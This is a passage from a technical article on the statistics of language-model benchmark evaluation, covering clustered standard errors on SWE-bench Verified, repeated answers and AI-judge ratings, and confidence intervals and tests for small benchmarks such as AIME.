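| Clustered formula × 12/11 | 100% | 55% |
| Bias-reduced (CV2) | 100% | 77% |
| Jackknife (CV3) | 100% | 113% |

For a 70% score, the clustered formula would typically give a standard error of about 3.4 points. That is too large for claims about new tasks from the same repositories (2.0 points) and too small for claims about new repositories (4.7 points).

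The bias-reduced estimator enlarges each cluster's deviation to make up for its pull on the average. It is exactly unbiased if the tasks are independent, as MacKinnon and colleagues note, but here it still falls short. The jackknife removes one repository at a time and recomputes the score. With $\bar{s}_{(-c)}$ for the score without repository $c$, its standard error is

$$SE_{\text{jackknife}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_c\left(\bar{s}_{(-c)}-\bar{s}\right)^2}$$

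MacKinnon and colleagues report that it usually gives the most reliable tests of the three types they discuss, though it can be too cautious. They also recommend looking at the individual leave-one-out results. A report should tell readers if a system's lead disappears when Django is left out.

A variance estimator that is right on average can still be far off in any one sample. In *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing*, Pustejovsky and Tipton (2016) develop bias-reduced estimators and tests that extend the Satterthwaite approximation, which chooses the degrees of freedom to match how variable the estimated variance is. Twelve repositories of equal size would give 11 degrees of freedom and a critical value of 2.2. The actual sizes give about 3.3 degrees of freedom and a critical value of roughly 3.0 if the tasks are independent, or about 1.8 and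 4.8 if $\rho$ is 0.034. A score of 70% would then have an interval of about ±13 to ±20 points for new repositories. The plug-in z-test is not justified here because the estimated variance is too unstable to treat as a constant.

The wild cluster bootstrap avoids choosing degrees of freedom. In one common version, the analyst assumes the null hypothesis is true, randomly chooses for each repository whether to flip the signs of all its deviations, and recomputes the t statistic. Repeating this many times shows how large the statistic tends to be by chance. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend including the method in most regression analyses, but acknowledge that it sometimes fails. With four repositories, there are only 16 combinations of signs, and reversing every sign in a combination leaves the absolute value of the t statistic unchanged. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore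 $2/16 = 0.125$, so the test can never reject at the 5% level. Getting below 0.05 requires at least six repositories.

None of these methods can supply information about repositories missing from the sample. For the 40-task evaluations, Qiu addressed this by widening the naive interval as on GSM-Symbolic, using ten earlier submissions as the pilot. Coverage was 0.94 to 0.95 in the designs that concentrated tasks in few repositories, even when there was only one repository. Using three earlier submissions worked nearly as well. The widening worked because the target was the score on all 500 tasks and the earlier systems had attempted all of them. For a claim about new repositories, the only real remedy is to test on more repositories.

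### A changing mix of subjects on MATH-500

A correction can fit the data well even when questions don't share a source. Qiu showed this with MATH-500, whose problems have no source labels, by grouping them into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty level. In one design, each simulated evaluation used all the problems from 12 of the 35 groups. The intraclass correlation was 0.40. The design effect predicted a standard deviation 3.14 times that of the comparison design, and the measured ratio was 2.87. Correcting the naive interval raised its coverage from 0.58 to 0.95.

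The problems within a group are not necessarily clustered in the same way as questions about one passage. In a second design, where every evaluation had the same mix of subjects and levels, the naive intervals had coverage of 0.99. They were too wide because the naive standard error still included differences between groups, which no longer varied from one evaluation to the next. If those differences make up 40% of the variance, the naive standard error is about 29% too large, which is enough by itself to raise coverage to 0.99.

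The extra variation in the first design came from the changing mix of problems. One evaluation might have many easy algebra problems and the next many hard geometry problems. The design effect measures how much variance a grouping explains, and it is correct whenever an evaluation draws whole groups at random, whatever causes the correlation. Qiu advises fixing the composition first, then estimating $\rho$ for the groups that still vary.

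On SWE-bench Verified, much of the apparent repository effect comes from differences in the mix of task difficulty. The standard deviation of 40-task scores was 7.1 points for random tasks and 9.0 for tasks from two repositories. When Qiu reweighted the scores to give each difficulty level its share of the full benchmark, the standard deviation fell to about 5.5 points in every design.

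## Several answers to each question and several judgments of each answer

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so evaluators often run a benchmark several times and average the results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a score based on one run could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Averaging over runs reduces this variation, but it also creates a new kind of cluster, because the answers to one question all depend on how hard that question is.

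### Question sampling noise and answer noise

Suppose a model answers each of $N$ independent questions $K$ times and every answer scores 0 or 1. As before, $x_i$ is the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly. The variance of the overall average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\mathrm{Var}(x_i) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[x_i(1-x_i)]}{K}\right]$$

This is the earlier formula with the answer noise, $\mathrm{E}[x_i(1-x_i)]$, divided by $K$. More answers per question therefore reduce answer noise but not question sampling noise, while more questions reduce both. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the same formula for AI agents. They point out that knowing every $x_i$ exactly would still leave uncertainty about tasks outside the benchmark.

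Two tests with the same average score can have very different mixtures of noise between questions and noise between repeated answers. NIST gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests, where a set of models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about simple tables) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether logical statements are valid). Accuracy varied more between questions on Penguins in a Table, while repeated answers to the same question varied more on Formal Fallacies. Repeating each question therefore improves precision more on Formal Fallacies.

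If new questions are available, asking them reduces the variance more than repeating old ones does. For a fixed total of $NK$ answers, the variance is proportional to $K\,\mathrm{Var}(x_i) + \mathrm{E}[x_i(1-x_i)]$, which is smallest when $K = 1$. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of using the same number of model calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that added new questions first and then new prompt wordings. Repeats make more sense on a published benchmark, where the number of questions is fixed.

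### Pooling the answers

Dividing the sample variance of all $NK$ scores by $NK$, as in the usual formula, treats ten answers to one question as if they were answers to ten different questions.

Miller has a convenient example in which the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their variance is 1/12, and the average of $x(1-x)$ is $1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6$. The total is 1/4, so question sampling noise accounts for a third of the variance of a single answer. That third is also the intraclass correlation between two answers to the same question, which gives a design effect of

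$$1 + \frac{K-1}{3} = \frac{K+2}{3}$$

With ten answers per question, the pooled variance is too small by a factor of 4, so the standard error is too small by a factor of 2. A nominal 5% test of one model's score against a fixed value would reject a correct value 33% of the time.

The solution is to average the $K$ answers to each question first, then apply the ordinary formula to the $N$ question averages $\bar{s}_i$:

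$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_i(\bar{s}_i-\bar{s})^2\right)}$$

The question averages differ partly because questions vary in difficulty and partly because answers vary by chance, so their sample variance already contains both kinds of noise in the right proportions. The standard error computed from these averages equals the clustered standard error with each question as a cluster, apart from a negligible factor. Miller and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) both recommend this method. If the questions also share passages or templates, the clustered formula uses the question averages in place of single scores.

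Each extra answer to a question reduces the variance by less than the one before. In Miller's example, two answers per question reduce it by a third and four by half, but even an unlimited number would reduce it by only two thirds.

### The same mistake in a comparison

Now suppose two models each have evenly spread success probabilities, and that these have a correlation of 0.5 across questions. The variance of the difference in success probability is

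$$\mathrm{Var}(x_A - x_B) = \frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{12} - 2 \times 0.5 \times \frac{1}{12} = \frac{1}{12}$$

The models generate their answers separately, so their answer noise adds up to $1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3$. An analyst who matches A's first answer with B's first, A's second with B's second and so on gets $NK$ differences. Treating these as independent makes the variance of the gap too small by a factor of

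$$\frac{1/12 + 1/(3K)}{(1/12 + 1/3)/K} = \frac{K+4}{5}$$

At $K = 10$ the factor is 2.8, and a nominal 5% test rejects a true null about 24% of the time. Pooling causes less error here than it does for a single score, because pairing removes some of the effect of question difficulty, which makes repeated answers alike.

In this example, an unpaired test on the pooled answers makes two mistakes with opposite effects. Ignoring the pairing makes the standard error too large, and treating answers to the same question as independent makes it too small. The two effects cancel exactly when there are two answers per question. With ten answers, the second effect is larger, and the false-positive rate is 20%.

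The next table shows the standard errors in points for a benchmark of 200 questions.

| | One model's score | Gap between two models |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per question, claim about new questions | 3.54 | 4.56 |
| Ten answers, pooled as 2,000 independent observations | 1.12 | 1.44 |
| Ten answers, claim about new questions | 2.24 | 2.42 |
| Ten answers, claim about these 200 questions | 0.91 | 1.29 |

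For a claim about these exact questions, the pooled standard error is slightly too large, by 22% for one score and 12% for the gap. The pooled variance still includes the differences in difficulty between questions, which are constants if the questions are fixed. Question averages are much worse for this purpose, with a standard error 2.4 times too large for one score and 1.9 times too large for the gap. The correct formula uses only the variation within each question:

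$$SE_{\text{these questions}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{v_i}{K}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the sample variance of the $K$ answers to question $i$. Its denominator is $K-1$, so the formula needs at least two answers per question. The standard error of the gap between two models is $\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}$. Pairing the models' scores by question doesn't change this, because once the questions are fixed, only the answer noise is left, and it is unrelated between models.

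### A correction to Miller's sample sizes

Miller uses the same setting to estimate how many questions a benchmark needs, but with the wrong paired variance. As calculated above, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference from 1/6 to 1/12, but the paper gives 1/9.

The error carries over into the worked examples. To detect a true gap of 3 points 80% of the time with a 5% test and no answer noise, the required number of questions is

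$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 1/12}{0.03^2} \approx 727$$

Miller gives 969. In another example, with 198 questions, Miller calculates that increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The correct figures are 12.9 and 6.8, so repeated answers help a little more than the paper suggests.

The figure of 727 applies only when there is no answer noise, which is possible on a multiple-choice test if the evaluator can read the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. With one sampled answer per question, the same calculation gives about 3,630 questions, and with ten answers, about 1,020. Miller's general advice that a new benchmark should have at least 1,000 questions therefore still holds after the correction, but for a model that samples its answers, it holds only with around ten answers per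 question.

### What averaging achieves on real benchmarks

Wang found that averaging over many answers per HumanEval problem lowers the paired standard error from about 4 points to 1 or 2 for two models near 50% accuracy. The smallest significant gap drops from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. Without pairing, averaging lowers the standard error only from 6 points to 4.

On MATH500, question sampling typically contributes less than half as much to the paired standard error as answer noise does. In the evenly spread example with two models, it contributes exactly half as much. The example is therefore fairly realistic for MATH500, and its factor of $(K+4)/5$ for pooled differences is roughly the upper end of what to expect there.

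Measuring question sampling noise separately takes some care when $K$ is small, because each question average still contains answer noise. For one model, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(x_i) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}_i) - \frac{1}{K}\times\frac{1}{N}\sum_i v_i$$

In the example with two models and five answers per question, skipping the equivalent subtraction for differences would overstate question sampling noise by 80%. Wang found an error of about 70% on MATH500 with five answers. The subtraction helps in deciding whether more repeats are worthwhile, but it should not be used when calculating the standard error of the score, which has to include both kinds of noise.

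Some evaluators try to eliminate answer noise by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Miller advises against this. Suppose a model's success probabilities on a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at the normal temperature. At temperature zero, the model always gives the answer it gave more often before, so every probability becomes 0 or 1. Answer noise disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. A score based on one answer per question is therefore no more precise than before, and repeating the questions no longer helps.

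Wang found much the same on CRUXEval, a code reasoning test. Most of the noise came from the answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from question sampling at 0.2, but the total was about the same. In practice, answers can vary even at temperature zero. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that scores at that setting still had a standard deviation above 1.5 points from run to run.

### Five checkpoints from one training run

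In one example, Wang's paper compares two training runs that started from the same model, testing saved copies (checkpoints) from each run on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified as training went on. Run B scored higher than run A throughout, but an unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference. A paired analysis gave a z statistic of 1.7 with one answer per task. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

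This is about what the variance formula predicts. The two models were so similar that question sampling contributed only about a sixth as much to the standard error as answer noise did. With that ratio, averaging five answers to each question should multiply the z statistic by 2.1, to about 3.6.

A training curve plots a model's score against training steps. Every checkpoint answers the same questions, so the curve's fluctuations reflect answer noise and real changes in the model, but not question sampling noise. Judging significance by how clearly two curves separate is therefore reasonable only when question sampling noise is small, as it was here.

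The z statistic of 3.5 is good evidence that these checkpoints from run B are better than those from run A, but it isn't evidence about other training runs. If run B had a lucky random seed (the number that determines its starting randomness), all five of its checkpoints share that luck, and averaging them doesn't remove it. Wang lists training seeds among the sources of noise, but we can't estimate their effect from one run of each kind. Showing that B's training method is better would require several runs of each method, with each run's average as one observation.

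Wang's data page also notes that SWE-bench tasks are clustered and that its standard errors don't account for this. The result therefore applies to new tasks from the same repositories and may be weaker for tasks from other projects.

### Which questions a Bayesian z-score refers to

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose a Bayesian way of comparing models. For each question they start with a uniform prior, meaning that every success probability is equally plausible, and update it with the model's repeated answers. They average the resulting estimates over the benchmark to get a score $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and compare two models using

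$$z = \frac{|\mu-\mu'|}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2}}$$

Their method ranks models in the same order as plain averages, so its main addition is a measure of uncertainty. They define the target as the model's average success probability on the benchmark's questions. The z-score therefore compares models on those questions only, and with enough repeats even a tiny gap becomes significant. The unpaired denominator is correct for this target because only answer noise counts.

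In one simulation by Hariri and colleagues, two imaginary models have true success rates of 62.1% and 60.8% on 30 fixed questions. It takes about 199 answers per question for z to reach 1.645, which they treat as 95% confidence that the ranking is correct, and about 285 for it to reach 1.96. For a claim about new questions, more answers to the same 30 questions might never be enough. If success probabilities were evenly spread, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models, question sampling alone would give the 1.3-point gap a standard error of 5.3 points, and z would never get much above 0.25.

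They also tested 20 real models on four sets of competition maths problems, with 80 answers per problem. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 came first on all four, and its lead over the second-place model passed their threshold each time. Each result alone applies only to the problems in that set. The same model's wins on four different sets are better evidence about new competition problems than any single z-score.

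### Repeated ratings by an AI judge

Many benchmarks have no answer key that a program can check, so another language model scores the answers. This judge's score for the same answer can also vary between tries. Some evaluators therefore have it rate each answer several times, but the extra ratings help very little.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference solution, using three prompts. Each judge rated each answer ten times. To measure how consistently a judge repeated its own mistakes, they calculated the correlation between ratings separately for right and wrong answers. On the 150 answers from VerifyBench, about half of which were right, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings carried as much information as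 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

More ratings would hardly help, because the effective number of ratings can't exceed $1/\rho$. For the least correlated judge under the standard prompt, ten ratings were equivalent to 1.81 independent ratings, twenty would be equivalent to 1.89, and the limit is 1.99. For the most correlated judge, the limit is 1.13. Across all of the study's settings, including a harder set of answers, a standard error that treats ten ratings as independent would typically be about 2.7 times too small.

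Treating the ratings as independent can also bias estimates of how accurate the judge is, since a judge that makes the same mistake ten times looks reliable. Zhang and Martinez fitted a statistical model that estimates a judge's error rates from its repeated ratings without using the right answers. When they assumed the ratings were independent, the model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings. Its 95% intervals for the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers never contained the rate calculated from human labels.

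Using different judges helps more than repeating one, but less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine had an effective size of 2.18. All nine were wrong on about 50 items (5.1%), when less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Treating correlated judgments as independent can inflate a z statistic, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) shows. The study used five open-weight models with two prompts each as ten judges, and asked them to choose between a better and a worse response to the same request. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. For one set of 100 response pairs, treating all 1,000 votes as independent gave a z statistic of 2.03. Averaging the ten votes on each pair first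 gave 1.52.

Over many such sets from one category of the test data, the pooled test was significant 79% of the time and the test on pair averages 52%. In two other categories, the tests almost always agreed. One response in each pair was better according to the benchmark's labels, so the extra significant results weren't false positives. But the pooled test underestimated the standard error, and it would do so equally when comparing two equally good systems.

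To calculate the standard error of a benchmark score, the analyst can average the ratings of each answer, then average the resulting answer scores for each question, and use the $N$ question averages. This standard error accounts for judging errors that are independent across questions.

### One judge for every question

Some judging errors are not independent across questions. If one judge with one prompt scores the whole benchmark and is too strict, every score is a little too low. The whole benchmark is then one cluster, and we cannot tell from the data how a different judge would have scored it.

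Messing separates the sources of this error. With $N$ items, $M$ judges and $V$ prompt wordings, and leaving out some smaller terms, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×judge}}}{NM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt×judge}}}{VM}$$

The last three terms don't contain $N$, so adding items doesn't reduce them. As the benchmark grows, the naive standard error shrinks towards zero, while the true one levels off.

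Messing estimated these terms with three judges on 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and the combination of prompt and judge made up another 12.4%. More than half of the variance would therefore remain even with unlimited items, and the standard error would fall by at most about 25%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would lower it by 49%, at nine times the cost. In this application and one that rated political ideology, naive standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, or too small by a factor of about 2 to 3.

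Messing also tested coverage on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot responses. AI judges scored 4,676 of these contests, and the target was the average over three judges and five prompts. Naive 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 contests, but only 78% coverage with 2,000. Adding contests narrowed the intervals without moving their centres closer to the target.

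The prompt's share of the variance depends heavily on which wordings count as equivalent. On MMLU, which needs no judge, four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and the prompt accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which didn't ask for a letter as the answer and so led to many cut-off responses. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%.

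Whether the standard error should include judge error again depends on the target. If a benchmark defines its score as the verdict of one particular judge, there is no other judge to generalise to. But most readers want to know how good the answers are, and for them the choice of judge is a source of error. Three judges give only a rough estimate of how much judges vary, for the same reason that three repositories provide little evidence about repositories in general.

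When two models are compared, a judge's strictness cancels out of the gap between their scores if it is equally strict with both, leaving only its tendency to favour one model's answers over the other's. Messing's formula doesn't include this interaction between model and judge, so the 43.8% for AILuminate can't be applied to a gap.

Messing measured a similar interaction, between model and harness, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks. The harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. How well a model suited a particular harness varied with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If this variation is independent between models, it adds $\sqrt{2} \times 3.5 \approx 4.9$ points of standard error to any comparison of two models made with one harness, however many tasks there are.

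An evaluator can check for the same problem with judges by having several of them score both models' answers and calculating the gap separately for each judge. If the gap changes a lot from judge to judge, a small standard error from any one of them is misleading. Agreement between judges is less conclusive, because they may share a bias. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, three leading models from different companies were each right on 91% to 93% of response pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. To detect a bias shared by all the judges, the evaluator needs some answers with trusted human labels.

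## Benchmarks with few questions

Even when every question is independent, the z-test can fail if there are few questions, because the standard error estimated from the scores can be far from the true one. Small benchmarks are common where questions are expensive to write or run. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, gives several examples (CLT is the central limit theorem). AIME has 15 competition problems, MLE-bench has 75 machine-learning competitions, and FrontierMath has about 300 advanced maths problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Large benchmarks have the same difficulty when small categories are scored separately.

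### When the standard error is zero

If a model solves all 20 questions on a test, the estimated variance $\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})$ is zero, so the standard error is zero and the 95% confidence interval contains only 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 90% gets a perfect score on about 12% of such tests, and in each of these cases the interval excludes the true accuracy.

Scores just below perfect are also a problem, because the estimated standard error depends on the score. At 90% accuracy, the true standard error on 20 questions is 6.7 points, but a lucky score of 19 gives an estimate of 4.9 points and an unlucky score of 16 gives 8.9. The interval therefore tends to be too narrow when the score is too high, which lowers the coverage to 88%. In a large sample, the estimated standard error varies too little for this to matter.

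Bowyer and colleagues found that some plug-in intervals had no width and others extended beyond 0% or 100% on a 20-question tool-use test from the software company LangChain. In this test, a model spells out strings by calling 26 tools, one for each letter. Both kinds of interval also appeared on a 2025 AIME exam, which has 15 problems.

Using a larger critical value from the t distribution doesn't help with a perfect score, because the estimated standard error is zero and any multiple of it is also zero. The t distribution also requires the estimated variance to be independent of the average, which isn't true of 0/1 scores.

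### Simulated coverage

To measure coverage, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0% and 100%. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% plug-in intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The bootstrap also performed poorly. If a model gets every question right, every resample has a perfect score, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, just like the plug-in interval.

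Perfect and zero scores, which give intervals with zero width, account for most of the shortfall at 100 questions. When all accuracies are equally likely, so is every number of correct answers from 0 to $n$, and a fraction $2/(n+1)$ of tests have a perfect or zero score. That is half of the tests with 3 questions, 18% with 10, 6.5% with 30 and 2.0% with 100. If the intervals in that last 2% had the normal coverage, overall coverage would be about 94.4%.

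### The Wilson interval

Two methods had close to the right coverage at every size. One is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927 and doesn't plug in an estimated variance at all. With 0/1 scores, any hypothetical accuracy $\theta$ implies its own standard error, $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$. The interval contains every $\theta$ that a test using this standard error would not reject, meaning every $\theta$ that satisfies

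$$|\bar{s}-\theta| \le z\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Squaring both sides and solving the quadratic equation gives the endpoints:

$$\frac{\bar{s}+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 18 correct answers out of 20, the plug-in interval runs from 76.9% to 103.1% and the Wilson interval from 69.9% to 97.2%. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 83.9% to 100%.

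The other method is Bayesian, with a uniform prior for the accuracy. After $k$ correct answers, the accuracy has a Beta$(1+k,\,1+n-k)$ distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of it. For a perfect score on 20 questions, the interval runs from 83.9% to 99.9%, almost the same as Wilson's.

The next table gives the exact coverage of 95% intervals, calculated from the binomial distribution.

| True accuracy | Plug-in, 20 questions | Wilson, 20 questions | Plug-in, 100 questions | Wilson, 100 questions |
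|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| 80% | 92% | 96% | 93% | 94% |
| 90% | 88% | 96% | 93% | 94% |
| 95% | 64% | 92% | 88% | 97% |

### How serious is the problem at 100 questions?

A reason to discount the Bayesian method's success in the main simulations is that they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. A 95% Bayesian interval then contains the true value 95% of the time on average, by construction.

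Bowyer and colleagues checked this by drawing accuracies from three other distributions, centred near 17%, 50% and 83%, while keeping the uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but the excess shrank fairly quickly as the number of questions grew. Results were similar with the accuracy fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%. The matched prior therefore made the Bayesian method look better than it otherwise would have, but it doesn't explain why the plug-in interval failed. The Wilson interval, which uses no prior, also did well.

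Wang accepts that the normal approximation works poorly below a few hundred questions but thinks that with 100 questions the errors are significant only "in the tails". This could refer to accuracies near 0% or 100% or to very high confidence levels, and it is true of both. In the table, the plug-in interval for 100 questions is reasonable up to 90% accuracy and clearly too narrow at 95%. Also, 2% of the simulated intervals had no width, so even a nominal 99.5% interval could have covered the true accuracy at most 98% of the time. Both cases matter in practice, because the best models on a nearly solved benchmark score close to 100%, and corrections for multiple comparisons depend on very small p-values.

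Newer simulations by Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, help to separate ordinary cases from extreme ones. The paper introduces evalstats, a Python package that chooses a statistical method for small AI evaluations automatically. Arawjo tested candidate methods on artificial data and on random subsets of real benchmark results. For one model's 0/1 scores, the 95% intervals had this coverage:

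| Questions | Plug-in, artificial data | Plug-in, real results | Wilson, artificial data | Wilson, real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 85% | 96% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 91% | 96% | 96% |
| 50 | 88% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| 100 | 91% | 95% | 95% | 96% |

The plug-in interval did worse on the 12 artificial accuracies because seven of them were within 10 points of 0% or 100%. On real results it was about right with 100 questions, which is consistent with Wang's remark, but not with 15 or 30. There is little reason to use it for a single 0/1 score on a small benchmark, because the Wilson interval works in all these cases and requires nothing extra.

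### Two models that disagree on a few questions

In a paired comparison, the standard error depends on the questions where the two models disagree, of which there may be only a few. Suppose A and B answer 30 questions and disagree on five, all of which A solves. The gap is 16.7 points, the paired standard error is 6.9 points and the p-value is 0.016. If B had also solved one question that A missed, the gap would be 13.3 points, the standard error 7.9 points and the p-value 0.093. If the models had agreed on every question, the standard error would be zero.

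If two models disagree on only three questions, the plug-in test can't reject at the 5% level, even when the same model is right on all three. With four disagreements, it rejects whenever the same model is right on all four, which happens 12.5% of the time if the models are equally good. With five, the false positive rate is 6.25%, still above the nominal 5%.

The exact McNemar test avoids the normal approximation. For a 5–0 split its p-value is

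$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625$$

so the result that looked significant at 0.016 isn't. The exact test can't reach significance with fewer than six disagreements. Its false-positive rate never exceeds 5% but is often far below that, so it misses real differences. A compromise called the mid-p test subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value when A and B differ in their number of wins. Here that gives $0.0625 - 0.0312 = 0.031$.

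Arawjo compared these tests on artificial 0/1 data from two models.

| Test | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact McNemar | 1.0% | 5.3% | 28% |
| Mid-p McNemar | 1.9% | 7.7% | 33% |
| Paired t-test | 2.8% | 8.3% | 37% |

The paired t-test is the plug-in test with a slightly larger critical value. It was conservative on average, because many small evaluations have too few disagreements to reject the null hypothesis, yet it detected more real differences than the other tests. Arawjo still recommends the mid-p test for 0/1 scores. That is a sensible default, but these results don't justify distrusting every paired t-test on a small benchmark.

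Intervals for the size of the gap are less reliable. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated paired comparisons and found that every non-Bayesian interval had much too little coverage in small samples. But they drew the two models' accuracies independently and uniformly, so the average gap was 33 points, far larger than the gap between most models that people need a test to separate. In a check with equal accuracies, the paired plug-in interval and their Bayesian interval had very similar coverage, but the Bayesian interval had much better coverage when the accuracies differed.

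In 2012, Bonett and Price published a simpler interval for 0/1 gaps, and Arawjo's simulations favour it. The method adds two imaginary questions to the data, one that only A solves and one that only B solves, and then applies the plug-in formula. The 5–0 split on 30 questions becomes 6–1 on 32, and the interval runs from 0.4 to 30.9 points, compared with 3.1 to 30.2 without the imaginary questions.

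In the artificial data, the lowest coverage in any setting was 92% for the Bonett–Price interval and 89% for the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. The Bayesian method detected 24% of real differences, compared with 20% for Bonett–Price. On real benchmark results, the two were almost equal on a score that combines interval width and coverage. Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian method performs worse beyond about 125 questions. The cause is probably computational. The method draws 10,000 candidate values from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the data. With more questions, very few candidates fit, so drawing more of them should help.

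### Other recommendations from evalstats

Some benchmarks give partial credit or ratings, so the Wilson interval and McNemar's test don't apply. For continuous scores between 0 and 1, Arawjo recommends a t interval on logit-transformed scores, which stretches the scale near its ends. In the artificial data with 15 items, this interval had 95% coverage for one model's average, and an ordinary t interval had 88%. For p-values, Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the paired differences. For the average gap in ratings on a 1-to-5 scale, a Bayesian interval based on a normal model did best.

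Arawjo advises against using bootstrap intervals when a benchmark has fewer than 100 questions. On artificial paired 0/1 data, no version of the bootstrap reached nominal coverage even with 100 questions, although several did on samples from real benchmarks.

When an evaluation compares several models on at least 30 questions, the simulations support using the Romano–Wolf procedure for p-values. It resamples the data to account for the correlation between comparisons, so it loses less power than a Bonferroni correction. With fewer questions, or when a group has fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, a more powerful version of Holm's. The package reports no statistics below 15 questions. The simulations don't include questions grouped by a shared source, so these recommendations apply to independent questions.

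Small samples also arise when people check an AI judge by labelling some of the answers it scored by hand. Evalstats uses prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's average error from the human labels and corrects the scores of all the answers. Its intervals include the uncertainty in that correction, which can be large with few labels. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that the judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and the human labels is at least 0.4. At that level, the judge's scores add about as much information as 50% more human labels.

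### Few questions in clusters

A perfect score makes the clustered standard error zero as well, because every question's deviation from the average is zero. To test clustered intervals more generally, Bowyer and colleagues gave each cluster $c$ its own success probability,

$$\theta_c \sim \mathrm{Beta}\left(d\theta,\; d(1-\theta)\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's overall accuracy and $d$ controls how similar the clusters are. The intraclass correlation in this model is $1/(d+1)$, so a small $d$ means strong clustering. They drew $\theta$ uniformly and $d$ from an exponential distribution with mean 1.

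In small samples, both the naive and the clustered plug-in intervals had too little coverage. Only the intervals from a Bayesian beta-binomial model with the same cluster structure had the right coverage at every sample size. This model combines a beta distribution for each cluster's success probability with a binomial distribution for the number of correct answers in that cluster.

As an example, suppose a model solves all 20 questions on a test with five passages and four questions per passage. The probability of getting all four questions on one passage right is

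$$\theta \times \frac{d\theta+1}{d+1} \times \frac{d\theta+2}{d+2} \times \frac{d\theta+3}{d+3}$$

This expression is close to $\theta^4$ when $d$ is very large, as for independent questions, and close to $\theta$ when $d$ is near zero, because the model then gets all four questions right or all four wrong. Raising it to the fifth power gives the probability of a perfect score. Averaging that probability over the prior for $d$ and taking the middle 95% of the resulting distribution of $\theta$ gives an interval from about 64% to 99.7%. Treating the questions as independent, with the same uniform prior for accuracy, gave 83.9% to 99.9%.

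The prior for $d$ has a large effect on this result. It implies an average intraclass correlation of about 0.6, which is higher than the estimates for single scores on DROP, MGSM and RACE-H. A perfect score contains almost no information about how much the passages differ, so the data can't correct a poorly chosen prior. If the analyst knew the correlation was 0.1, the interval would start at about 81%.

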